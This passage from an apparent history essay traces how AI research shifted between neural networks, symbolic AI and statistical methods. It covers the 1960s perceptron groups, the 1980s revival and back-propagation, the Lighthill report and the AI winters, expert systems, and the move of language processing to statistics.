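The second group worked under Charles Rosen at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) on a machine called Minos. They also failed to train more than one layer, and by 1966 their money was running out. Some of them had been impressed by symbolic programs that turned photographs into line drawings and matched the drawings with stored descriptions of blocks. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the programming language of symbolic AI. Then they built Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its own actions.

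Of the three groups, this one came closest to being persuaded. Its members had evidence that their approach had stalled and that another was producing results, but they also had a financial reason to switch. Rosen needed up to two years to convince ARPA to fund the robot, partly because some of the people he had to win over disliked perceptrons and knew his team's background. The group's change of view was also incomplete. Nils Nilsson, a leading member, still thought neural networks would be useful some day but believed the group had taken them about as far as it could.

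Rosenblatt was never convinced. He went on building a perceptron called Tobermory, which was meant to see, hear and speak, but he could not get as much money as he wanted. Marvin Denicoff, who managed grants at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that his office worked with sums of $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or millions. Denicoff thought ARPA did not give Rosenblatt that kind of money because he wasn't offering a large practical payoff, and was certain that the difficulty arose well before the book. Marshall Yovits, who had funded the first perceptron, doubted that a larger machine would have achieved anything. A Cornell colleague blamed the Mansfield Amendment, a rule in the 1970 defence budget that limited military funding to research of direct military use, but this can explain only the last stage of the decline.

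Rosenblatt, the leading opponent of the new orthodoxy, died in a boating accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday. His death fits Planck's principle poorly, because the other two groups had left about five years earlier and AI researchers had already given up the approach he advocated.

None of the researchers in these groups said that the 1969 book had changed their mind. Their recollections may be unreliable because they were speaking in 1989, when neural networks were fashionable again and it was more comfortable to remember having kept some faith in them. But the technical failures also appear in papers and books they wrote at the time, including one by Nilsson in 1965.

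*Perceptrons* may have had more influence on people who had not yet chosen a subject. Minsky said that he and Papert had proved all the easy conjectures and "didn't leave anything for students to do". The psychologist David Rumelhart taught courses on both the book and a collection on symbolic methods that Minsky had edited a year earlier, and built his own work on the collection. If others chose the same way, the book mainly steered newcomers away from neural networks, after many established researchers had already moved to other subjects.

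### Who kept working, and who came back

A few researchers kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, including Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen, Christoph von der Malsburg and Geoffrey Hinton in Europe, and Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Much of their work moved closer to psychology and neuroscience, where a model of memory or the visual system could be interesting even if it did not lead to an intelligent machine. The field was relatively strong in Europe, and the 1973 Lighthill report on British AI treated computer modelling of the nervous system as one of AI's three main branches.

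Some people also left during those years because of an argument. David Marr had published neural models of parts of the brain, but by the early 1970s he had come to think that describing what neurons do did not explain what task the brain was performing or why a given method would perform it. He turned to machine vision and to analysing the tasks themselves, largely with the methods of symbolic AI. His change of view is one of the clearest cases of persuasion in this history, and it led him away from the approach that later succeeded.

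In 1979 Hinton and Anderson organised a small meeting at La Jolla, California, for people who were doing similar work but were not in contact. The Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) group grew out of this meeting and was formed in 1981 at the University of California, San Diego. Several of its members had converted to neural networks from other approaches. Rumelhart turned to networks because of the difficulties of using symbols to represent the stock knowledge that people use to interpret a situation. His colleague Donald Norman had listed properties that he thought any model of the mind must have, such as tolerance of errors and of missing information, and critics had told him that nobody could build such a model. He later wrote that the group's networks had exactly those properties.

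These researchers had found that the symbolic approach handled some of their problems badly, and they switched when they encountered an alternative that seemed to do better. They had been modeling memory and perception in cognitive psychology, so they could apply the new method to questions they already knew.

Neural networks also drew physicists to the field after 1982, when the physicist John Hopfield described a network by analogy with systems in statistical physics. In 1985 Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and David Ackley extended the analogy with the Boltzmann machine, a network whose hidden units could be trained. It was the first strong sign that the problem of training hidden units, on which Widrow, Nilsson and Rosenblatt had all been stuck, could be solved.

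### What back-propagation solved

The LMS rule adjusts a network's weights using the difference between each output unit's value and the correct value. It cannot train the weights leading into hidden units, because nobody knows what values those units should have had. In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a solution called back-propagation, which measures a hidden unit's share of the error by how strongly the unit influences the output units that were wrong.

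The solution depends on a change in the units themselves. Earlier networks used units that jumped from 0 to 1 at a threshold. A tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on the output of such a unit, so it gives no hint about which way to move the weight. Rumelhart and colleagues used a smooth S-shaped curve instead, so that every small change in a weight makes a small, calculable difference to the output. Training then goes through four steps:

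1. Present an example and let the signals run forward through the network to produce an output, o.
2. For each output unit, compare o with the target t and compute an error signal, δ = (t − o) × o(1 − o). The factor o(1 − o) is the slope of the curve at that point.
3. For each hidden unit with output h, take the error signal of every output unit it feeds, multiply each by the connecting weight w, add them up, and multiply by the hidden unit's own slope. This gives δ = h(1 − h) × Σ wδ, where the δ on the right belongs to the output units.
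4. Change each weight by η × δ × the signal that arrived along that connection, where δ is the error signal of the receiving unit and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

Suppose an output unit gives 0.6 when it should give 1. Its error signal is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096. A hidden unit with output 0.5 connects to it with a weight of 2, so the hidden unit's error signal is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.096 = 0.048. If the hidden unit receives an input of 1 and the learning rate η is 0.5, the weight on that input rises by 0.024. If the hidden unit's weight to the output were −2, the same calculation would lower the input weight by 0.024, because a more active hidden unit would then move the output further from 1.

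Repeating these steps adjusts the weights to reduce the total error. The procedure can get stuck at weights that are better than any nearby but not the best overall. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that this rarely mattered in practice, and they presented their results as an answer to Minsky and Papert's challenge about networks with several layers. One of their networks learned parity for four inputs after 2,825 passes through all 16 possible patterns, or 45,200 presentations.

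Minsky and Papert were not persuaded. In the 1988 edition of their book, they wrote that nobody could tell whether 45,200 trials was a good or bad result for such a small problem without a theory of why it took so many. They also warned that methods that climb step by step towards a solution tend to fail on larger problems. Once again, each side looked at the same result and drew the conclusion it already favoured.

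#### An idea that came too early

Back-propagation was not entirely new in 1986. Rosenblatt had described a "back-propagating" correction procedure in 1962, though without a theory of how well it would work, and control engineers were using related mathematics by the 1960s. Paul Werbos developed an equivalent method as a Harvard doctoral student in the early 1970s. He told Olazaran that he took it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 as a way round the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky was not interested. When asked about something else, Minsky remembered the idea and said he had thought it impractical because it learned slowly and was likely to get stuck. Werbos's thesis committee accepted the method only after he applied it to political forecasting.

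Computing power may have played some part. Minsky thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive, while Papert said anyone could have run the 1986 experiments in the 1960s without much funding. If Papert is right, Werbos was held back by a lack of interested readers. Few people in AI were still looking for a way to train networks with several layers, and those who judged his work had little reason to want one. By 1986 a group of people had been looking for years, and David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently arrived at similar methods.

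### The new arrivals

The field then grew quickly. A meeting at Santa Barbara in 1985 had 60 participants, and the next one, at Snowbird, Utah, in 1986, had 160 and turned people away. The first large international conference, in San Diego in 1987, drew 1,500, and its successor in 1988 drew 2,200. Widrow went to Snowbird after two decades away from the field. When a speaker mentioned that Widrow had done something similar in 1963, nobody in the room recognised him, so he raised his hand and introduced himself. He returned to neural networks and by 1988 was president of the field's international society.

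*The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology* (1991), by the management researchers Rappa and Debackere, surveys people who entered the field in these years. They estimate that the field had perhaps a few hundred researchers worldwide in the early 1970s and several thousand by the end of the 1980s. From books, journals and conference proceedings of 1988 and 1989, they identified more than 3,000 people working on neural networks and found addresses for 2,037 of them. In February 1990 they mailed 2,074 twelve-page questionnaires, since a few people had two addresses. They received 720 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 38.4% after allowing for undelivered and duplicate copies. The respondents matched the people surveyed in geography, type of institution and discipline.

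Rappa and Debackere classed a quarter of the respondents as pioneers, meaning they had entered the field before it was widely accepted. This fits Olazaran's report, citing the same survey, that a quarter had entered before 1984. For a closer comparison, Rappa and Debackere took 377 people in universities, 95 of them pioneers and 282 later entrants.

| | Pioneers (95) | Later entrants (282) |
|---|---|---|
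| Began as students | nearly 70% | about 54% |
| Average age on entry, students | 24.3 | 25.8 |
| Average age on entry, after final degree | 34.3 | 37.0 |
| Prior professional experience of those entering after final degree | 8.1 years | 8.8 years |

A difference this large between the shares of students would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. It agrees with a later study, summarised in Learning Planet Institute's *Quantifying the rise and fall of research fields* (2022), that found small interdisciplinary teams of early-career researchers in the first stages of technical fields and large specialised teams in the last.

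The respondents also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much different factors had influenced their decision to enter the field. Pioneers gave more weight than later entrants to the intellectual appeal of neural networks, and less to the opinions of leading researchers, the successes of others, the prospect of recognition, the availability of funding and the lack of other promising topics. Students and people who already had their degrees differed very little, except that students cared less about money. Rappa and Debackere conclude that pioneers differ from later entrants in an attitude that is present from the start of a career and that young and experienced researchers can share.

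When asked how long they would continue at the current rate of progress, pioneers typically expected more than ten years, while later entrants expected two to five. Pioneers would also have been less influenced to leave by leading researchers' negative opinions or the loss of funding.

#### Who was missing from the survey

The questionnaire went only to people still publishing on neural networks in 1988–89, so it missed researchers who had left over worries about funding and those who had died, such as Rosenblatt. Pioneers who cared a great deal about other people's opinions would mostly have left during the 1970s, when those opinions were unfavourable. The indifference to opinion and funding that Rappa and Debackere found may therefore describe the people who stayed through the bad years better than those who began the work. The answers about why people entered the field also rely on memory,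 sometimes of decisions made decades earlier, and respondents may have preferred to remember being drawn by the ideas.

Rappa and Debackere raise a related doubt about the share of students. Pioneers who entered after their degrees were about ten years older than those who entered as students, so more of them may have retired. Of the 95 pioneers, about 66 had started as students and 29 after their degrees. By a rough calculation, there would have to be about 27 more in the second group for students to make up only 54%, as they did among later entrants. The survey would therefore have had to miss nearly half of that group, and none of the former students, to account for the whole difference. That is a lot to miss, but it is possible, since members of the field had reasons to leave for two decades.

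### Did entry or conversion drive the revival?

Most of the growth in the number of people working on neural networks clearly came from new entrants. Olazaran reports an earlier count by Rappa and Debackere in which the community grew from 200 members to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988, so at least five in six of the later members were new to it. But the count includes only people who already used neural networks, so it cannot show how many AI researchers converted to them. Measuring how much of the change in AI as a whole came from entry, exit and conversion would require records of all AI researchers at two dates, which none of these sources has.

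The survey's "entrants" had very different backgrounds. In the full sample, about 34% came from electrical engineering, 19% from the physical sciences and 18% from computer science. In the university sample, roughly 160 of the 377 had finished their highest degree before starting on neural networks, and the later arrivals among them were on average 37 years old with almost nine years of professional experience. These people were new to AI but were changing subject within existing careers, which gives Planck's principle little support.

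It is harder to tell why they moved. Later entrants gave more weight to the successes of other researchers and the views of leading ones. They may have been following fashion or responding to evidence. A physicist who took up neural networks after reading about back-propagation in 1986, for example, was responding to a real result. A questionnaire that asks how important other people's success was cannot separate the two motives. Funding was also becoming available at the time. In 1988 a study directed by Widrow for DARPA (formerly ARPA) led to a proposal for a programme of $390 million over eight years, and the agency approved $33 million over 28 months.

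Among established believers in symbolic AI, Rumelhart and Norman converted to neural networks, but Minsky and Papert did not. In 1988 the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not account for the structure of thought, such as the fact that anyone who can think that Mary loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Mary. At best, they said, networks described how a brain might carry out symbolic processes. By 1990 neural networks had become an accepted approach alongside symbolic AI but had not replaced it, so the revival could succeed without winning over its main opponents.

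The first reversal looks different because much of it came from established researchers changing what they worked on, before any change of generation. That is why the groups at Stanford and SRI stopped working on neural networks in the 1960s. Researchers could change topics without changing their minds, as Widrow did when he left the subject without accepting the arguments against it and came back when it recovered.

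The model of false paradigms described earlier may explain why neural network research survived. In that model, an approach dies out if its rivals control enough of the jobs. Symbolic AI dominated the main American AI laboratories but did not control jobs in psychology, neuroscience or electrical engineering, where people who worked on neural networks could still earn a living. There they developed models of memory and of self-organising networks that newcomers took up in the 1980s. Widrow's learning rule remained in use in telephone equipment, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams derived back-propagation by generalising it.

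It is less certain that the revival needed these people. Several researchers invented back-propagation independently, so someone would probably have found it without them. The difference between its reception in the early 1970s and in 1986 suggests that the persistent few mattered more as an audience and as organisers than as inventors. Hinton and Anderson had brought the scattered researchers together seven years before the method became well known. Their success does not make persistence a good policy in general, because nobody surveyed the researchers who stayed for twenty years with an approach that never recovered. At the time, those researchers would have looked much the same as the ones who kept working on neural networks.

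## The AI winters of the 1970s and late 1980s

The funders who gave up on neural networks in the 1960s kept supporting symbolic AI generously, but it had its own setbacks in the 1970s and late 1980s. People now call both episodes AI winters, periods when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. Researchers, funders or customers can each cause a winter by changing their minds, even if the other groups do not.

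### The Lighthill report

In September 1971 Brian Flowers, who chaired Britain's Science Research Council, asked the Cambridge mathematician Sir James Lighthill for an independent opinion of AI. The council was the main funder of British university science and was receiving more and more AI applications. Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh was also pressing for an American computer, the DEC-10, and the council was worried about costs, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). Lighthill was an expert on fluid flow and had never worked on AI. He spent 39 days on his survey, which the council published in 1973 with replies from four other scientists. The collection, by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, is now known as the *Lighthill Report*.

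Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or assemble products. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and mind. Category B was the building of robots, which its supporters hoped would join the other two into one science. Lighthill thought that A and C had made respectable progress, though less than people had expected, and that B had been the greatest disappointment. Without B, A and C were separate work in engineering and biology, and there was no single field of AI to fund.

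Lighthill blamed part of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion. Many early AI programs searched through sequences of steps, and the number of sequences multiplies with every step. If a program has ten options at each step, looking ten steps ahead means checking ten billion sequences. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further in the same time. Lighthill wrote that in automatic theorem proving the explosion quickly cancelled out the benefit of faster computers. Programs did better when programmers supplied detailed knowledge of one subject, so he expected progress to come from specialised fields and the general science of AI to decline.

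The council may have wanted the criticisms in Lighthill's report. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered him in a particular direction beforehand. Agar also traces the criticisms to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. If so, the most important change of mind in Britain came before Lighthill began his review.

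### How researchers replied

Lighthill's critics and supporters divided largely by where they worked. Michie complained into the 1980s that Lighthill was unqualified and hasty and had consulted too few AI experts. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist outside AI, basically agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh but cared most about what it revealed about human thought, objected only that Lighthill gave more weight to the brain's hardware than to its software.

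John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, gave the fullest answer in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He said that Lighthill's categories left out the main purpose of AI, which was to study problem solving itself, whether in animals or machines. He also said that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. The word "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. In the example above, a heuristic that reliably discards seven of the ten options at each step would let the same computer look about 21 steps ahead instead of ten, but it is difficult to find one that doesn't discard the right option.

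McCarthy and Lighthill agreed that programs needed a lot of knowledge about their subject. Lighthill took this as a sign that general methods had failed, while McCarthy thought that how to represent such knowledge was the central problem of the field. But McCarthy also complained of the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone makes a computer do something new and reports it without explaining how the program works. He also criticised the inventors of general problem-solving schemes for publishing predictions that had turned out wrong.

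From the late 1960s, researchers in symbolic AI changed their minds about what to work on, moving away from searching for one powerful reasoning method and towards representing knowledge. Lighthill did not cause this change, which led to the products that companies bought in the 1980s.

### What happened to the money in the 1970s

The online edition of Lighthill and colleagues describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Many of them never read Lighthill's arguments, so they can't have been persuaded by them. Lam (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, explains that the report gave undecided committees an opinion to build on. He was an official on a research funding board and did jury service in the same period, and he noticed that members of both groups were reluctant to speak until somebody offered a strong opinion, which the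 others gratefully took up.

British funding for AI returned in the early 1980s, mainly because Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project, a national programme to build a new kind of computer. Needham, who had sided with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a review in 1982 that recommended significantly upgrading staff and facilities at Edinburgh. Lighthill did not change his view. He replied that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh by allowing the university to sideline Michie, and in 1986 he told an interviewer that AI had developed very much as he had forecast.

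In the United States, the pressure came from Congress. By Haigh's dating, Congress barred ARPA specifically from funding work unrelated to military needs three years after the Mansfield Amendment. Legislators in the Vietnam years feared that the armed forces had too much power over university research, a concern unrelated to whether AI worked. ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, attached more conditions to its grants. Haigh considers it unclear whether Lighthill's report influenced funders abroad at all.

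Outside the laboratories that had depended on ARPA, AI kept growing. SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had 1,241 members in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978, so at least 64% of its 1978 members had joined since Lighthill's report came out. The whole ACM grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. SIGART membership cost little and included people who did no AI research, so it is a better measure of interest than of employment. But its growth is hard to reconcile with a general retreat, and Haigh suspects that the 1970s winter seems so prominent because most of the people who later wrote memoirs came from the few laboratories that lost funding.

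### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist's decisions by applying hand-written rules. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford developed the idea in programs such as Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. A knowledge engineer interviewed the specialist and wrote down candidate rules, which a separate program, the inference engine, applied to test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer followed the chain of rules back to the cause and corrected it.

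Suppose a system for checking computer orders has two rules. One adds a controller if an order includes a disk drive but no controller. The other adds a second cabinet if the parts don't fit in the first. The system keeps applying rules until no rule's conditions hold. A customer who adds a disk drive may therefore end up with a second cabinet, though no single rule connects the two. This lets a few rules cover many cases, but changing one rule can alter results that seem unrelated to it.

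The most famous commercial expert system was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built to configure computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC sold its computers in many combinations of parts. The first version of XCON had 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups selling expert systems multiplied, and Feigenbaum co-founded three. He also led a campaign in the United States that presented the Fifth Generation project as a major economic threat.

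Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how companies that bought software to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, whose rules had to be rewritten when products or procedures changed. Few companies could afford so many specialists, particularly since the boom had driven up their wages. Haigh contrasts expert systems with database software, which also moved from laboratories to start-ups in those years but thrived.

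The market for Lisp machines also collapsed. Two companies that grew out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the language of symbolic AI. In the late 1980s cheaper general-purpose workstations began to run Lisp about as well, and Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987. Customers who switched learned that they could run their Lisp programs on cheaper hardware, which gave them no reason to change their view of symbolic AI.

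### Warnings and the end of the state programmes

Some researchers saw this coming. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale University introduced a panel on "The Dark Ages of AI". In a passage quoted in *A History of AI*, he described a "deep unease" among researchers who had been around for more than about four years. Newcomers to the boom were presumably more cheerful. He then imagined the worst case five years on, in which military programmes would collapse, Japan would give up, every start-up would fail, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". He noted that some people already called this the "AI winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. According to the Wikipedia article *AI winter*, Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky gave business a similar warning at the same meeting.

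These warnings were about expectations, so a researcher could think that customers had been promised far too much and still believe, as Minsky did, that symbolic AI was the right approach.

McDermott's scenario was close to what happened to the big public programmes. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, vision and language would work on a large scale once hardware improved. Its speech recognition work went well, but other projects disappointed, and at the end of 1987 it abandoned its flagship plan for a self-driving military vehicle, partly because of budget cuts. DARPA's leaders then moved the money towards high-performance numerical computing.

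Britain's Alvey Programme revived AI funding in 1983 and ran for about five years. The government followed it with nothing on the same scale. Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 after ten years, without the commercial success its rivals had feared. In 1990 Lam was already asking whether Alvey and the Japanese were spending money on intellectually stimulating work too far from any application, much the same complaint as Lighthill's.

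### How far AI shrank

Haigh returns to the subject in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM. His three columns include several measures of the field's size, and the later ones show a much deeper decline than any in the 1970s.

| Measure | 1970s | Late 1980s onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences | Nearly 1,000 registrants at the international AI conference in 1977 | Combined attendance peaked in 1986, reached its low around 1999 and fully recovered in the early 2010s |
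| Use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in English texts | Rose steadily | Fell in the 1990s, and by 2010 was below a third of its peak |
| Turing Awards for AI, computing's highest honour | Two, in 1971 and 1975 | None from 1995 to 2010 |
| Standard US computing curriculum | An optional course in 1978 | One of ten subjects for all students in 1991 |

Attendance is the most direct of these measures, but it includes people who weren't researchers. McDermott's audience in 1984 included many people from business, and by then the meeting felt like a trade show. If the business people stopped coming, attendance would fall sharply without any researchers leaving AI. The curriculum moved in the opposite direction, perhaps because universities change slowly. These measures also mainly cover Britain and the United States, while in South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the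 late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Leaving, renaming and changing method

Haigh found no evidence that established AI professors left in large numbers. The loss of grants mainly hurt graduate students and postdocs, so the field probably shrank in universities more because fewer people entered than because members left. Some researchers did leave, including Terry Winograd. He had written SHRDLU, which discussed a table of toy blocks in English, and Lighthill had praised the program. Winograd later said that its famous dialogue was carefully scripted and that the program had never worked reliably. He turned to software design and the study of how people use computers.

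Other people kept building expert systems but stopped calling them that. Companies went on encoding rules in software, and in the 1990s they called it "business logic". Project names from these years are therefore a poor guide to what people believed or did, and anyone counting papers on "expert systems" would mistake many changes of vocabulary for changes of belief.

Some researchers changed their methods. Judea Pearl was an expert on heuristic search, but by the mid-1980s he was developing Bayesian networks, which represent uncertain knowledge as probabilities that change as evidence arrives. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has said that leading members of both the logical and the neural-network camps adopted a probabilistic approach within a few years.

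### Drew McDermott gives up on logic

The best-documented change of mind within symbolic AI is McDermott's. He had belonged to a group, sometimes called logicists, that included McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. They wanted to write ordinary knowledge about time, objects and causes as sentences in formal logic before deciding how a program would use it. Logic suited this plan because what follows from a set of logical sentences doesn't depend on the program doing the reasoning. McDermott had worked on a logic of time and, with Jon Doyle, on non-monotonic logic, which allows a conclusion to be withdrawn when new information arrives. In *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987), he said he no longer believed in the logicist project.

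He argued that it depended on an unspoken premise, that much everyday reasoning is deduction or close to it. In a deduction, true premises guarantee the conclusion. Someone who sees a wet street and infers that it rained is not deducing, since a cleaning lorry might have passed. Planning a journey is not deduction either. If most thinking is like this, knowing what follows logically from a set of facts does little to show what a sensible program should conclude from them.

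A problem that McDermott had published with Steve Hanks in 1986 suggested that non-monotonic logic did not fill the gap as it was supposed to. In the problem, somebody loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a person who is alive at the start. The logic's default rule is that things stay as they are unless something changes them, and it selects the stories with the fewest unnecessary exceptions.

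1. In the intended story the gun stays loaded during the wait, and the shot kills the victim. The exception is that the victim stops being alive.
2. In another story the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait, and the victim survives. The exception is that the gun stops being loaded.

Each story has one exception, so the logic favors neither and implies only that one or the other happened. A simple program that works forward through time gets the right answer at once. McDermott concluded that researchers would have to study knowledge together with the programs that use it.

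The journal printed McDermott's paper with a large set of commentaries, including one by Hayes titled "A Critique of Pure Treason". Logicists usually replied that logic gives a precise way to state what a program knows, and that using it this way doesn't commit anyone to the view that thinking is deduction. Others tried to solve the problem in the shooting example. One proposal was to prefer stories in which exceptions happen as late as possible, which rules out the gun becoming unloaded early. They treated the problem as a puzzle within the programme, whereas McDermott saw it as a reason to leave. Kuhn would have expected both reactions. McCarthy went on working with logic for the rest of his career.

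McDermott changed his research agenda but stayed in AI and kept working on planning. He gave his technical reasons in print at the time, which is much stronger evidence of persuasion than recollections gathered decades later. This is still only one case, and having co-authored the shooting problem, he was unusually well placed to see how serious it was.

### Evidence or money

The winter of the 1970s poorly fits the idea of a correction by evidence, in which funders would stop paying for what failed and keep paying for what worked, and researchers would change their views. Lighthill's individual judgements held up fairly well, and Lam thought in 1990 that Lighthill had probably been right more often than wrong. He was right that recognising printed characters was within reach and recognising ordinary speech was not, but he was too pessimistic about machine translation. Yet few people in AI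 changed their minds because of his judgements, and the US Congress acted for other reasons. British funding later returned to symbolic AI because of competition from Japan.

This is roughly what one would expect if funding fell but beliefs stayed the same. The evidence from the late 1980s is more mixed. Customers responded to evidence, since they could compare the cost of maintaining an expert system with what it saved them. Expert systems also never regained their former standing, even when AI became fashionable again in the 2010s. DARPA's retreat is harder to classify because disappointing results and budget cuts came at the same time.

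Many researchers kept their old beliefs after the money was gone. Doug Lenat had led Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge by hand, since the early 1980s. When the consortium paying for it broke up in 1994, the project continued at a private company. That year, a member of the AI group at Manchester University was so committed to formal logic that he insisted AI should stand for "automated inference". The loss of money also cannot explain why Pearl turned to probability in the mid-1980s, while the boom was at its height, or why McDermott rejected a research programme whose problems he had helped to find.

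The shortage of grants probably had more effect on who joined. With fewer newcomers, the people already in AI made up more of the field than they would have in a boom, so their changes of mind probably account for more of its turn towards probability. Those who arrived in the later 1990s often learned the subject from Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which covered logic and neural networks but emphasized probabilistic methods.

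## Language processing moves from rules to statistics, 1988–2005

The turn towards probability went furthest in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, recall that very few papers at the field's main conference were statistical in 1990, and that nearly all were ten years later. Both argued for the change, which may bias their recollection, but counts of the papers themselves support its outline. The field's professional society, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), keeps its papers in a public archive, the ACL Anthology, which analysts have used to track both research topics and the people working on them.

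### Translating a phrase by rules and by counts

A rule-based translator uses a dictionary and a grammar that people have written. To translate the French phrase *forte pluie*, it looks up *forte* ("strong") and *pluie* ("rain"), applies its rule for an adjective followed by a noun, and produces "strong rain". An English speaker would say "heavy rain". A linguist can add a rule that translates *fort* as "heavy" before words for rain, another that translates it as "high" before *fièvre* ("fever"), and so on for other phrases.

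A statistical translator uses a large collection of sentences paired with their translations to estimate how often each English word corresponds to each French one. Suppose "strong" is translated as *fort* 40% of the time and "heavy" only 10%, because "heavy" is usually *lourd*. The program also counts words in ordinary English text, and suppose it finds "heavy rain" 25 times as often as "strong rain". It multiplies the two figures for each candidate translation, giving "strong rain" 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and "heavy rain" 0.1 × 25 = 2.5. It therefore chooses "heavy rain", though nobody has given it any facts about weather.

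The program looks for the English sentence E that maximises P(F|E) × P(E), where F is the French sentence. The first factor is the probability that E would be translated as F, and the second is the probability that anyone would say E at all. By Bayes' rule, the product is proportional to the probability of E given F, so the program is looking for the most probable translation.

The linguist Noam Chomsky had published a famous objection to this kind of model in 1957. He argued that nobody had ever said "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" or the same words in reverse order, so a statistical model would reject both for the same reason, although only the first is grammatical. Lee, in *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that*, treats this as a prediction that such models would always run short of data, and thinks it was a good one because reasonable phrases are still missing from billions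 of words of text.

Researchers at IBM dealt with the shortage using a method called smoothing. To estimate how likely a word is after two others, they blended its frequency after that exact pair, its frequency after the second word alone, and its frequency overall. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If "furiously" has never followed "ideas sleep" but follows "sleep" one time in a thousand, and is one word in 100,000 overall, its estimate is 0 + 0.0003 + 0.000001, or about 0.0003. In the reversed sentence, "green" follows "sleep ideas". If it has never followed that pair or "ideas" alone, and is one word in 10,000 overall, its estimate is 0.00001, about a thirtieth as large. Two sentences that nobody has ever said can therefore have very different probabilities.

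Liberman (2010), in *Fred Jelinek*, cites a 2000 paper by Fernando Pereira as showing that Chomsky's claim was false of statistical models in general, but the field had already changed by then. In 1969 Chomsky had gone further and called the notion of a sentence's probability useless, and Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, recalls that most experts in language processing and AI agreed. They changed their practice without waiting for a refutation, so something else must have led them to change.

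### From speech recognition to translation

The statistical method came from IBM's speech recognition group. Frederick Jelinek, who led the group from 1972, had a doctorate in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that IBM took up speech recognition because it feared customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and speech recognition would use a lot of it. At first only four members of the group knew anything about speech. IBM lent it three linguists, one of whom offered to write a small grammar but never did. All three later returned to their former department, and the group estimated its model of English by counting three-word sequences.

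Jelinek's group treated speech recognition as recovering a message sent through a noisy channel. The formula is the same as the one for translation, with the recorded sounds in place of the French sentence.

ARPA was paying several universities and companies to build speech systems, most of which used hand-written rules and stored templates. The rivals could not easily compare results because each had its own task. IBM's researchers invented perplexity to measure how hard a task was. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the system has to choose between at each point. By Jelinek's figures, IBM's first task had a perplexity of about 7 and ARPA's about 2. ARPA's project was still declared a success, on the grounds that it had met its goals.

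In 1987 some of the group tried the same approach on translation. They chose French because it is close to English and because the Canadian parliament publishes its proceedings in both languages. None of them spoke French, so they took a two-week course. They submitted their first results to the 1988 meeting of COLING, an international conference on computational linguistics. An anonymous reviewer wrote that everyone had recognised the statistical approach as mistaken by 1950, and that "the crude force of computers is not science". Others at the conference presumably disagreed, because its proceedings include the group's paper describing the method, *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988). The paper showed that people who knew little French could build a working translator from counts, without a French grammar.

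### Scores as a condition of funding

In 1966 a committee under John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later Pierce published a letter comparing speech recognition researchers to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He wrote that each of them built an elaborate system from which nobody learned anything definite. According to Liberman, most American companies and universities then either worked only on very small speech recognition problems or left the field.

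Charles Wayne, a programme manager, started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986 and organised it to answer that complaint. Every group received the same training material and took the same test, and software scored the results with a formula fixed in advance. Liberman calls this the common task method. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, argue that no other kind of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America. Many researchers complained that the frequent tests felt like being back in kindergarten. But the tests gave DARPA evidence of steady progress to show its critics. They also made it easier for newcomers to join, because they no longer had to define a problem and collect the data for it themselves.

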